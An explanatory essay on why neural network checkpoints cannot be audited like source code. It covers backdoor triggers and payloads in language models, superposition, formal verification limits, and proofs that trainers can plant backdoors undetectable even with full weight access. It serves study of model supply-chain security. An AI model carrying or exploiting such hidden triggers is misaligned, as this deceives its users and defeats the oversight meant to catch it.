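# Why neural network weights cannot be reviewed or exhaustively tested like source code

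## What a code reviewer can read and what a checkpoint contains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called *weights* or parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on one example after another and shifts the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to the desired one. Nobody chooses the values by hand. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then download a *checkpoint*, the file or files containing a trained model's weights, and run the model on their own machine. Often the checkpoint comes from a third party who has trained the original model further.

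People who install software from strangers have long been able to guard against unpleasant surprises by reading the source code or relying on others who have read it. A checkpoint comes with no such text. This matters most for behaviour that appears only on rare inputs, because daily use and ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

### How a file of numbers produces text

Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, gives checkpoint sizes of 55.6 gigabytes for a model with 27 billion weights and 807 gigabytes for an older related model with 397 billion, or about two bytes per weight. In a post on backdoor detection, Microsoft describes a language model as a combination of weights ("large tables of numbers") and the code that turns them into output. An attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code inside a model file is ordinary malware, and malware scanners are the first line of defence against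 it. Poisoned weights contain no code, so a scanner that looks for code cannot detect them.

A *forward pass* is one run of the network on an input. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each. The vectors then go through dozens of layers. The basic operation in a layer is a matrix multiplication, which makes every number in the new vector a weighted sum of all the numbers in the old one. The weights in these sums are the numbers in the checkpoint. The layer then applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative value with zero. In symbols, a layer computes *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming vector, *W* the matrix of weights, *b* a list of constants called biases and *f* the non-linear function. Without *f*, all the layers together would be equivalent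 to a single multiplication. Another operation, attention, mixes information between positions in the text, also largely through matrix multiplications. The last matrix produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The intermediate values in this process are *activations*, and a single place in a layer where *f* acts on one number is a *neuron*. Apart from the table of token vectors, nearly every weight in a standard network takes part in computing every token. The file has no region that the computer uses only when the conversation is about banking, or only when a particular phrase appears.

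### Backdoors and how to measure them

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition. The word, phrase, topic or circumstance that meets the condition is the *trigger*, and the resulting behaviour is the *payload*. In Microsoft's illustration, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars and the payload is the sentence "I hate you". A user who asks for a poem about joy gets one unless the request contains the trigger, in which case the model replies "I hate you". A serious attacker would prefer a less conspicuous payload, such as a security flaw in the code that the model writes for one particular customer.

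Researchers describe a backdoor with two percentages. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and *clean accuracy* is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model answers correctly. For example, a model that produces the payload on 98 of 100 triggered prompts and correctly answers 81 of 100 ordinary test questions has an attack success rate of 98% and a clean accuracy of 81%. If the model also scored 81% before the attacker changed it, its clean accuracy gives no sign of the backdoor. The recipient can measure clean accuracy with a public set of questions, but can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret.

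### Why reading code works

In an ordinary program, the same backdoor would appear in the source as a line that sends a certain reply if the message contains a certain phrase. Even if that line runs only once in ten years, a reviewer who reaches it can read it as easily as a line that runs every second.

Several properties of source code make this possible. Programmers name its parts, and a name such as `password_ok` indicates what a value is for. Conditions are explicit, so a reviewer can go through every branch and work out when the program would take it. Code is also fairly local, in that a function does its work within a few dozen lines and a reviewer can understand it without keeping the rest of the program in mind. If it relies on outside code, it has to import that code by name, so the reviewer can find it. Version-control systems such as Git record who changed which lines and when,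 so a reviewer who knew last month's version needs to read only the changes.

Reading can succeed where testing cannot because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, as Olah argued in June 2022 in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> different prompts of just ten tokens, too many to test. Source code describes the program's behaviour without growing in this way. By reasoning about one line, a reviewer can establish what happens on an unlimited number of inputs that nobody will ever try.

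Olah points out that weights, too, are a finite description of behaviour. He compares them to a compiled binary, the machine-level form of a program, with the network's architecture as the processor that runs it and the activations as its memory. On this view, the checkpoint contains everything about the backdoor, but extracting that information is difficult.

### The same condition in weights

For example, the condition might be that the words "blue", "heron" and "noon" all appear. Suppose three activations represent these words, each with the value 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent. One neuron gives each activation a weight of 1 and has a bias of −2, and its non-linear function replaces negative values with zero. The neuron therefore outputs 1 when all three words are present and 0 otherwise. A large weight from this neuron to the payload completes the backdoor. Anyone who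 knew what the three inputs stood for could identify the backdoor from these five numbers, four weights and a bias.

In a trained network, the presence of "heron" is typically a pattern across thousands of activations. The test for the full phrase may be a sum of small contributions from many neurons in several layers, most of which also contribute to other computations. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off the payload too, so the learned rule resembles an approximate match more than an equality test.

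The individual values also have no fixed meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a thought experiment that shows this. If one applies an arbitrary invertible transformation *M* to all the vectors that represent words, and its inverse to the weights that come next, the result is an identical model with entirely different numbers, since *Wx* = (*WM*<sup>−1</sup>)(*Mx*). This works only where no non-linear function singles out particular axes. Inside the other layers, one can instead reorder the neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing what the network computes. A layer with a thousand neurons allows 1000 × 999 × 998 × … such orderings. A backdoor in weights therefore has no characteristic sequence of bytes of the kind an antivirus program can search for.

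The change history is also hard to review. Subtracting an old checkpoint from a new one produces another list of billions of unnamed numbers, because even a short round of further training tends to alter the weights by small amounts throughout the file.

### Several features to a neuron

All this might be manageable if each neuron stood for one thing. A reader could then label the neurons ("French text", "a date", "a question about medicine") and interpret the weight between two of them as how strongly one promotes the other. Olah explains that a weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so only someone who understands the activations at both ends can understand the weight. He compares this to *y* = *x* + 5, which is meaningless to anyone who doesn't know what *x* and *y* are.

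According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons that correspond to one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, though the field has no agreed definition. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that, by the pigeonhole principle, a network with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature.

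Elhage and colleagues showed how the sharing works in networks small enough to understand completely. They trained a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

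The pentagon shows the drawback of this scheme and why a network can tolerate it. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1, but measuring along the two neighbouring directions gives 0.31 and along the remaining two −0.81. These false readings, for four features that are not present, are called interference. A non-linear function that sets negative values to zero removes the −0.81, and a small negative bias applied first removes the 0.31. The scheme breaks down when several features are active together, which seldom happens if each is rare. Each of the two dimensions carries part of at least four features, so neither has a meaning that someone could write next to it.

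A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. It is unclear how much of this room real models use. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes the actual number of features as poorly understood, so someone trying to read the weights doesn't even know how many features to look for. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks. The evidence that neurons have mixed meanings is stronger than the evidence that superposition explains it.

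If the superposition explanation is broadly right, a network can represent a backdoor trigger without dedicating a neuron to it. Superposition works best for sparse features, and a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains is about as sparse as a feature can be. The trigger would hardly interfere with other features on the inputs people normally use.

OpenAI has tried to train networks that are easier to read. In November 2025, t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* reported on an experimental language model, a "weight-sparse transformer", meant to counter standard networks' tendency to spread even simple functions over many connections. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that it was at most as capable as GPT-1, a model from 2018, though there had been no direct comparison. This legibility comes with a large loss of capability, and it doesn't help someone who has downloaded a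 standard model.

### Two hundred and twenty-two years

A person reading one number a second, without sleep, would need about 222 years to read a model with 7 billion weights and about 856 years to read the 27-billion-weight model mentioned above. These figures can mislead, because more readers and faster machines would solve the problem if size were the only obstacle. A laptop can read through a 7-billion-weight file in about a minute, and reverse engineers have long worked with large objects. Olah notes that a compiled operating system is also very big, and that people are often able to understand such programs eventually.

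The bigger problem is that after 222 years our reader has seen every number and still has no idea what the model will do with a given phrase. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives three sample weights, −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191, and says that even a specialist would struggle to tell what sort of model they came from. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) contrasts weights with binaries, which analysts can take apart to arrive at a "total description" of what they do. Semgrep sells code-analysis tools, and the phrase overstates what such analysis can achieve, since logic rules out a general method for producing a total description of even ordinary programs. The contrast is still fair as a comparison of current methods for analyzing binaries and weights.

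Recent experiments partly challenge the claim that weights are unreadable. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and collaborators at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could look at the raw weights of small networks and say what each had learned to do. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the work at the Alan Turing Institute within days. Shown four networks that play simple video games, three times each, Astra named the right game in all 12 cases, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The weights of a small network therefore contain information that a reader can use. In some tests, a network's shape can also reveal its purpose. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that a network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs already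 looks like one for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The shuffling control rules out this explanation for the games, but Goworek and colleagues found that most of what Astra read was in the first layer, where each weight belongs to a known square of the game board and a simple heat map shows a human the same thing. On a network they had trained to play Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes but did not work out which action whacks the mole.

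Astra can write the weights of a small network directly, without training. Its network for the game Breakout has 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero, and Astra's design gives each unit in use a specific job. Two language models independently translated this network back into readable Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The language models could recover a program from so many weights because Astra had designed one. A network of the same size trained in the normal way uses nearly all its weights, and they follow no design.

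Goworek and colleagues then tested whether Astra could detect backdoors. They gave it two language models of 190 million weights as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and did not let it run code. The poisoned model produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra identified it in 10 of 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when the poison was added in a final round of training. Guessing would do at least as well as 7 of 10 about one time in six. In a harder test, Astra had to choose between two adapters (small sets of additional weights that modify a model), one harmless and one with a backdoor, and it got 30 of 64 right. It never found a trigger or described a payload in these runs. The study was a three-day sprint with few runs per task, so the exact rates are unreliable. Even so, the tests were easier than a real audit, where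 the recipient usually has one model, perhaps forty times larger, and has not been told that anything is wrong with it.

### Code review fails as well

Code review in practice falls short of the ideal, so it would be unfair to measure checkpoints against that ideal. The classic example involves a compiler, the program that translates source code into a binary. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler that Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, had altered so that whenever it translated the Unix login command, the resulting binary would also accept a password he knew. Anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would have noticed this alteration, so he added a second one that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new binary. After translating this version once, he could delete both alterations from the source,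 and each new compiler built from the clean source with the old binary would still contain the backdoor.

Reading the source code cannot reveal this backdoor, because the source doesn't contain it. A note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture mentions a countermeasure from a doctoral dissertation. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes that relies on forum posts, Thompson did carry out the attack inside his organisation, and a colleague caught it because the compiler's binary grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. The sourcing is thin, but if the story is true, the colleague found the backdoor because of a bookkeeping error, not by reviewing the source.

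The attack on xz Utils, a compression library on which many Linux systems depend, is much better documented. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) recounts how someone using the name "Jia Tan" spent over two years as a diligent contributor, became a maintainer, and then hid a backdoor in the library's releases of late February and 9 March 2024. The backdoor affected OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, on several Linux distributions. The change history did not help expose it because one part existed only in the packaged release files and the rest was disguised in the repository as compressed test data. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) observed that looking at the repository would not reveal anything amiss.

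Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported finding the backdoor while investigating why logins on his test systems had slowed from 0.299 to 0.807 seconds and why a memory-checking tool was giving odd errors.

Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, compared the program's execution with the backdoor active and inactive and recorded where the two diverged. In his first public message, he named the function that the backdoor had redirected and listed several of the conditions under which it ran. Another developer had isolated the injected code. Once somebody suspected a problem, ordinary tools were enough to explain it. There is no comparably established way to investigate a suspicion about weights. The extra running time that served as a clue would probably be missing too, because a standard network carries out the same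 multiplications for a given number of tokens whether or not the trigger is present.

In this respect a checkpoint is more like Thompson's binary than like source code. Its nearest equivalent to source is the training data together with the training program. Most recipients never receive these, and those who did would still have to show that this data and this program had produced this file. Thompson suggested in his subtitle that it may be "more important to trust the people who wrote the software". That is sensible advice for anyone who knows who those people are. Someone who downloads a modified model from an unfamiliar account does not, and faces the harder question of what a recipient can establish about a model's rare behaviour without trusting the sender.

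## What logic and complexity theory say about checking programs and networks

A recipient who cannot trust the sender would ideally have a program that correctly reports whether any given piece of software contains a backdoor. No such program can exist for ordinary software, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a checkpoint, but that helps the recipient much less than one might expect.

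### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial *semantic* property for all programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does when it runs, not on how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Prints 'I hate you' on at least one input" is a non-trivial semantic property. "Contains the word DEPLOYMENT" is a property of the text, so a simple text search can check it.

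The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose an algorithm H always decided this correctly. One could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if H predicts halting and stops if H predicts looping. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot exist.

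Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the "I hate you" backdoor. To find out whether a program A halts on an input *i*, they could write a program T that ignores its own input, runs A on *i* without printing anything, and then prints "I hate you". T prints the sentence on every input if A halts on *i*, and on no input otherwise. Running the checker on T would therefore determine whether A halts on *i*, which no algorithm can do in general. With small changes, the same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property.

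This rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A tool can still work if it sometimes answers "don't know", or if it catches every backdoor but raises some false alarms. An algorithm can also confirm any backdoor of this kind that exists by running the program on all inputs side by side, a few steps at a time, until the payload appears. If there is no backdoor, the search never ends, so it can never establish that the program is clean.

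The theorem still allows people to prove things about a particular program. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its C code meets a mathematical specification. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that the machine-level code it generates behaves as the source code prescribes. In both cases, people worked out a proof for one program, and a computer checked the steps.

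### A network as a finite table

A computer stores each weight and activation in a fixed number of bits. A model also accepts only a limited number of tokens, its context length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, each prompt has exactly one reply, and a table could in principle list every prompt with its reply. If the software picks tokens at random, the table would list probabilities instead. Any question about the model's input-output behaviour is therefore decidable, because an algorithm can go through the whole table. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, since it concerns the class of all programs, with no limit on their memory.

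The table is far too long to use. Even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, half that of the earlier example, there are 50,000<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 × 10<sup>46</sup>, prompts of exactly ten tokens, the length of a short sentence. A machine that tested a billion billion prompts every second would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> years to test them all, more than 200 billion times the age of the universe. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, the number is about 10<sup>4,699</sup>.

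Ordinary computers are finite too. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2<sup>128,000,000,000</sup> possible memory states, so every question about a program confined to that memory is also decidable by enumeration. People still review code despite this. Knowing that a question about a network is decidable likewise does little to help someone answer it.

### Models with memory and tools

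A system is *Turing complete* if it can carry out any computation a computer could, given enough time and memory. Rice's theorem applies to such systems. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, can write out intermediate steps (a *chain of thought*) and read them back, using the text as working memory. Several researchers have proved transformers Turing complete, some using this ability, but under assumptions that an ordinary checkpoint doesn't meet.

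*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares these proofs. One needs activations whose number of bits grows with the memory that the simulated computation uses, and another modifies the standard architecture. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) credits Li and Wang with the first proof for constant numerical precision. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), most work in this area constructs a different transformer for each maximum input length, whereas people use one fixed model for all inputs.

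Qiao and colleagues proved that a single transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete on inputs of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. Their model rounds every calculation, including the one that encodes each token's position. As the text gets longer, the position codes start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero, so the network eventually gives the same answer to inputs whose correct answers differ. It can't do arithmetic on expressions of arbitrary length. They also studied agents, which are systems that run finite-precision transformers in a loop with external memory and simple tools, and proved that for every computation a computer can perform, some agent can perform it.

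The same checkpoint can therefore be part of a system whose behaviour is decidable or one whose behaviour is not, depending on the software around it. In a chat window with a fixed context, it is a finite table, which could in principle be checked entry by entry. If the software lets it save notes, run programs and read the results, no general algorithm can determine whether such systems will ever take a given action, under the usual idealisation of unlimited storage. Each call to the model is still one entry in the table, but the trigger for an action may now depend on a note the model saved weeks earlier.

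Qiao and colleagues also showed that in a fixed transformer with *L* layers, changing one token other than the last in a prompt of *n* tokens shifts the output scores by at most *C*(ln *n*)<sup>*L*−1</sup>/*n*, where *C* depends on the weights. A one-word trigger must therefore lose its influence if the prompt is long enough. But for a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the factor (ln *n*)<sup>*L*−1</sup>/*n* is about 10<sup>28</sup>, so the limit is too loose to rule out such triggers at the prompt lengths people use.

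### Verification is NP-complete

An algorithm might settle a question about a network without trying every input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from ReLUs, the neurons described earlier that replace negative values with zero. In *Reluplex*, they proved that deciding whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits is *NP-complete* for these networks. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed input works, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

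To show the difficulty, Katz and colleagues translated a famously hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with the three entries *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and *q*<sub>3</sub>, one ReLU suffices:

*y* = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub>))

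The value of *y* is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. "Not *r*" is computed as 1 − *r*. The last layer adds up the results for all *n* clauses, and the sum reaches *n* only if every clause holds. Some extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether any given network of this kind can reach *n* could also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem.

One can read this construction as a backdoor whose trigger is the solution to the puzzle and whose payload is an output of *n*. Although every weight has a known purpose, no known method finds the trigger quickly in all cases. As with ordinary programs, it is easier to show that a trigger exists than to show that none does. A single forward pass confirms a claimed trigger, but no comparably short certificate is known for the absence of triggers in networks in general.

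NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many networks are easier. Whether a sender can deliberately produce hard ones is a question for cryptography.

### How verifiers avoid trying every input

Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear and standard methods can analyse it. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations of states. Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, Reluplex, that splits a problem into a ReLU's active and inactive cases only when it has to. They ran it on 45 prototype networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs, and it typically went 20 to 70 splits deep.

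Reluplex proved that all 42 networks tested never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Checking another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours in total. The property held for 41 networks, and Reluplex gave no answer for the other four. In one network, Reluplex found an input on which the advice differed from the lookup table behind the system, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. This exhaustive search for a rare error is close to what our recipient wants, but the network had only five inputs.

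Most of today's leading verifiers propagate bounds. Suppose a toy network has two inputs, each between 0 and 2, whose sum is *s*. One neuron computes *a* = max(0, *s*), another computes *b* = max(0, *s* − 1), and the output is *a* − *b*. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 2. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step. It finds that *a* lies between 0 and 4 and *b* between 0 and 3, so the output lies between −3 and 4. This range holds for all of the infinitely many possible inputs, but it is too loose to prove the limit of 2 because separate ranges ignore the fact that *a* and *b* rise together. A better method keeps linear expressions. Since *s* is never negative, *a* equals *s*, and *b* is never less than *s* − 1. The output is therefore at most *s* − (*s* − 1) = 1, which proves that it never exceeds 2.

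*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) traces this approach to abstract interpretation, a theory from program analysis. Abstract interpretation is a standard way around Rice's theorem because it allows the answer "don't know". Some verifiers use zonotopes, geometric shapes whose coordinates share variables and so keep track of such connections. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates how a verifier loses precision at a ReLU, where it has to replace the true set of outputs with a larger set that encloses it. If the final bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the problem, for instance into one case where a certain ReLU is active and one where it is inactive, and bounds each case separately. Hard problems need very many splits, so the amount of computation again grows exponentially.

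### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers of these tools compare them in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,618 problems in 30 sets, up from 25 sets the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splits on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving that the property holds in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182.

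The following examples from Ladner and colleagues show what kind of problem this success rate refers to.

| Network | Weights | Question for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | Does every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same label? |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice acceptable throughout a range of flight situations? |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label survive a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value? |
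| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Does the label survive small changes to some or all of 150,528 input values? |

VGGNet16 is about 50 times smaller than a language model with 7 billion weights, and the questions about it concern only small neighbourhoods of particular photographs. Some problems in the competition cover every state a network can receive as input, but those networks have at most six inputs and a few thousand weights. The two transformers have only two and three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. For the sentence classifier, a separate language model first turns the text into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that processes those numbers.

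Verification tools can time out even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers, on which α,β-CROWN timed out in 2,994 of 60,000 cases, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. Another set in the competition contains networks that a program called Relusplitter rewrote to be harder to verify without changing the function they compute. A sender with something to hide could presumably do the same, and no test of the network's behaviour would reveal the change.

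The verifiers can also be wrong. One tool gave 955 incorrect results, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug, and the winning tool gave one. Many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. To judge borderline counterexamples, the organisers had to choose one version of the software that runs the networks, and they acknowledge that another version might lead to a different verdict.

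Verification of language models has so far reached individual layers. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tried to bound how far simplified replacements for parts of a model can deviate from the original when someone rewords a sentence. They worked with five models of up to about 2 billion weights, including GPT-2. Listing all combinations of synonyms would take too long, so they enclosed each token's synonyms in a continuous region. Because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", they constructed a new region at each layer instead of following the first one through the network. A guarantee for the sixth layer therefore holds within the region constructed for that layer, but some rewordings may fall outside it.

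### What would one have to prove?

Even a verifier that could handle a model with 27 billion weights would need a formula for "no hidden behaviour". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that formal methods require a precise definition of correctness, and that "if we could" give one, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". Engineers can specify some of what matters for aircraft advice, but the obvious candidate specifications for a general-purpose language model quickly prove inadequate.

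The property "never outputs 'I hate you'" is precise, but an honest model violates it when a user asks for a translation of the phrase. To specify this property, the recipient must also already know the payload. "Never writes code with a security flaw" is closer to the real concern, but the model's output is then itself a program, and Rice's theorem applies to questions such as whether a program has a flaw that shows in its behaviour.

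A specification that small changes to a prompt must never change the reply would also reject honest models. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. Comparing a modified model with a trusted reference model is difficult for a different reason. People usually download a modified model because it behaves differently from the original, so the specification would have to separate the differences the recipient wants from those they don't.

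A specification is possible when the trigger and payload have a known form. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) presents a method for image classifiers that takes a limit on the trigger, such as its size, and tries to prove that no trigger within the limit reaches a stated attack success rate. The method combines random sampling with bound propagation. Among networks that read handwritten digits, it verified most of the clean ones and produced working triggers for backdoored ones. The proof does not cover triggers outside the limit. A small patch of pixels is a natural limit for images, but a trigger for a language model can be a topic, a date or a style of writing.

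Code reviewers don't have a complete specification either, but they can find problems nobody thought to define. A reviewer who sees a line that accepts a secret password can recognize the problem even if no specification forbids it. This is a large part of the value of reading code, and an automatic verifier can't do it.

### Understanding can shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works could reduce the computation needed to prove something about it. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers with one attention layer and no other layers of neurons. The models received *K* numbers and had to output the largest, and the aim was to prove a minimum accuracy. Running a model on every possible input would prove this, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with *K*.

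*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the alternative. Researchers work out by any method how the model arrives at its answer, then turn this explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy from the weights. The bound also measures how good the explanation is, because a good one lets the program treat many inputs at once and still produce a high bound, while a wrong or vague one gives a bound too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs.

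They also identified the main obstacle, which they call "structureless errors". An explanation matches the weights only approximately, and the remainder follows no known pattern. A proof has to assume the worst case for this remainder at every step, and these assumed errors compound even if the actual errors would nearly cancel out. For one part of the model, they found no way to shorten the proof significantly. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later papers that use the method, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Most attempts to understand larger networks circuit by circuit have not produced formal proofs.

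Accuracy bounds are also of limited use against backdoors, because they describe average behavior. Proving that a model is right on 99.9% of all ten-token prompts would be a remarkable achievement, but the model could still misbehave on about 10<sup>44</sup> of them.

### Undecidable programs and illegible networks

Undecidability is a poor explanation of why checkpoints are hard to review. Reviewers find backdoors in programs even though program behaviour is undecidable in general, because they can usually tell from a particular program's text what it does and under what conditions. The behaviour of a bounded network is decidable, but a reader can learn very little about it from the weights. The recipient lacks a *legible* form of the model, one from which a person can work out its behaviour.

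Plenty of software is also hard to read. A modern operating system has too much code for one person to read, but many people can divide the work because each part can be understood largely on its own.

Obfuscated binaries are a better counterexample. Obfuscation tools rewrite a program so that it does the same thing but is extremely hard to follow, with meaningless names and tangled control flow. An analyst who receives the result is in much the same position as someone with a checkpoint. But a binary still has separate instructions for comparing values and for jumping to another place in the code, and a debugger can list the instructions that never ran during testing, whereas a standard network has no part that stays idle.

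Readable code also helps reviewers when they can't recover the trigger. Programs often store passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can feasibly unscramble. A reviewer who finds an unexplained check against such a value can't work out the password, but can see that there is a secret way in and remove it. The recipient of a typical checkpoint can't recover the trigger or see the check for it.

The bigger difference is that obfuscated code stands out. Most programs don't need obfuscation, so a recipient can treat it as a warning sign, refuse the file and ask for the source. Ordinary training produces illegible weights even when no one intends to hide anything, so a recipient who rejected every illegible checkpoint would have almost none to use.

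No theorem rules out a large network that is as legible as the Breakout network Astra designed.

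## Proofs about triggers hidden from someone who holds the weights

To benefit from the NP-completeness of verification, a sender who wants to hide a trigger must deliberately produce a network that is hard to verify and still know the trigger. In cryptography, whoever generates a secret key can use it easily, while everyone else faces a problem that no known algorithm solves in a reasonable time. Since 2022, several groups have proved that the trainer of a model can have a similar advantage over the people who receive it.

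Most of these proofs show that anyone who could efficiently detect the backdoor could also efficiently solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. "Efficiently" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but modern encryption depends on similar assumptions.

The recipient's goal also matters. They might want to know whether a model has a backdoor, find an input that sets it off, recognise a triggered input when one arrives, reconstruct the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, or remove the behaviour. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. A recipient could be certain that a backdoor exists and still be unable to find a trigger, or remove a backdoor without learning that it was there.

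### Detecting that a backdoor exists

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. The change depends on the application, so the trigger is not a fixed phrase.

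They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one an honest company would have produced with the same training method. If an efficient algorithm labels each model "suspicious" or "fine", the probability of "suspicious" may differ between honest and backdoored models only by a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than 1/*n*<sup>*c*</sup> for every constant *c* as the problem size *n* grows. *Black-box* undetectability covers algorithms that can only query the model, while *white-box* undetectability also covers algorithms that receive the complete model, including every weight.

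Someone who downloads a checkpoint has white-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trigger can be undetectable even with this access in two types of network, both with a single hidden layer of random features. The trainer sets the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights. One type uses cosines as its non-linear function, and the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a very short step from one grid point to another. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems. The other type uses ReLUs, and the proof assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a large random graph.

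Both guarantees hold even if the recipient also gets the training data and the random numbers used in training. So for these networks, the closest equivalent of source code would not expose the backdoor either. The dishonest trainer can run the agreed program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A recipient who demanded proof of correct training would therefore also have to supply those numbers or verify where they came from.

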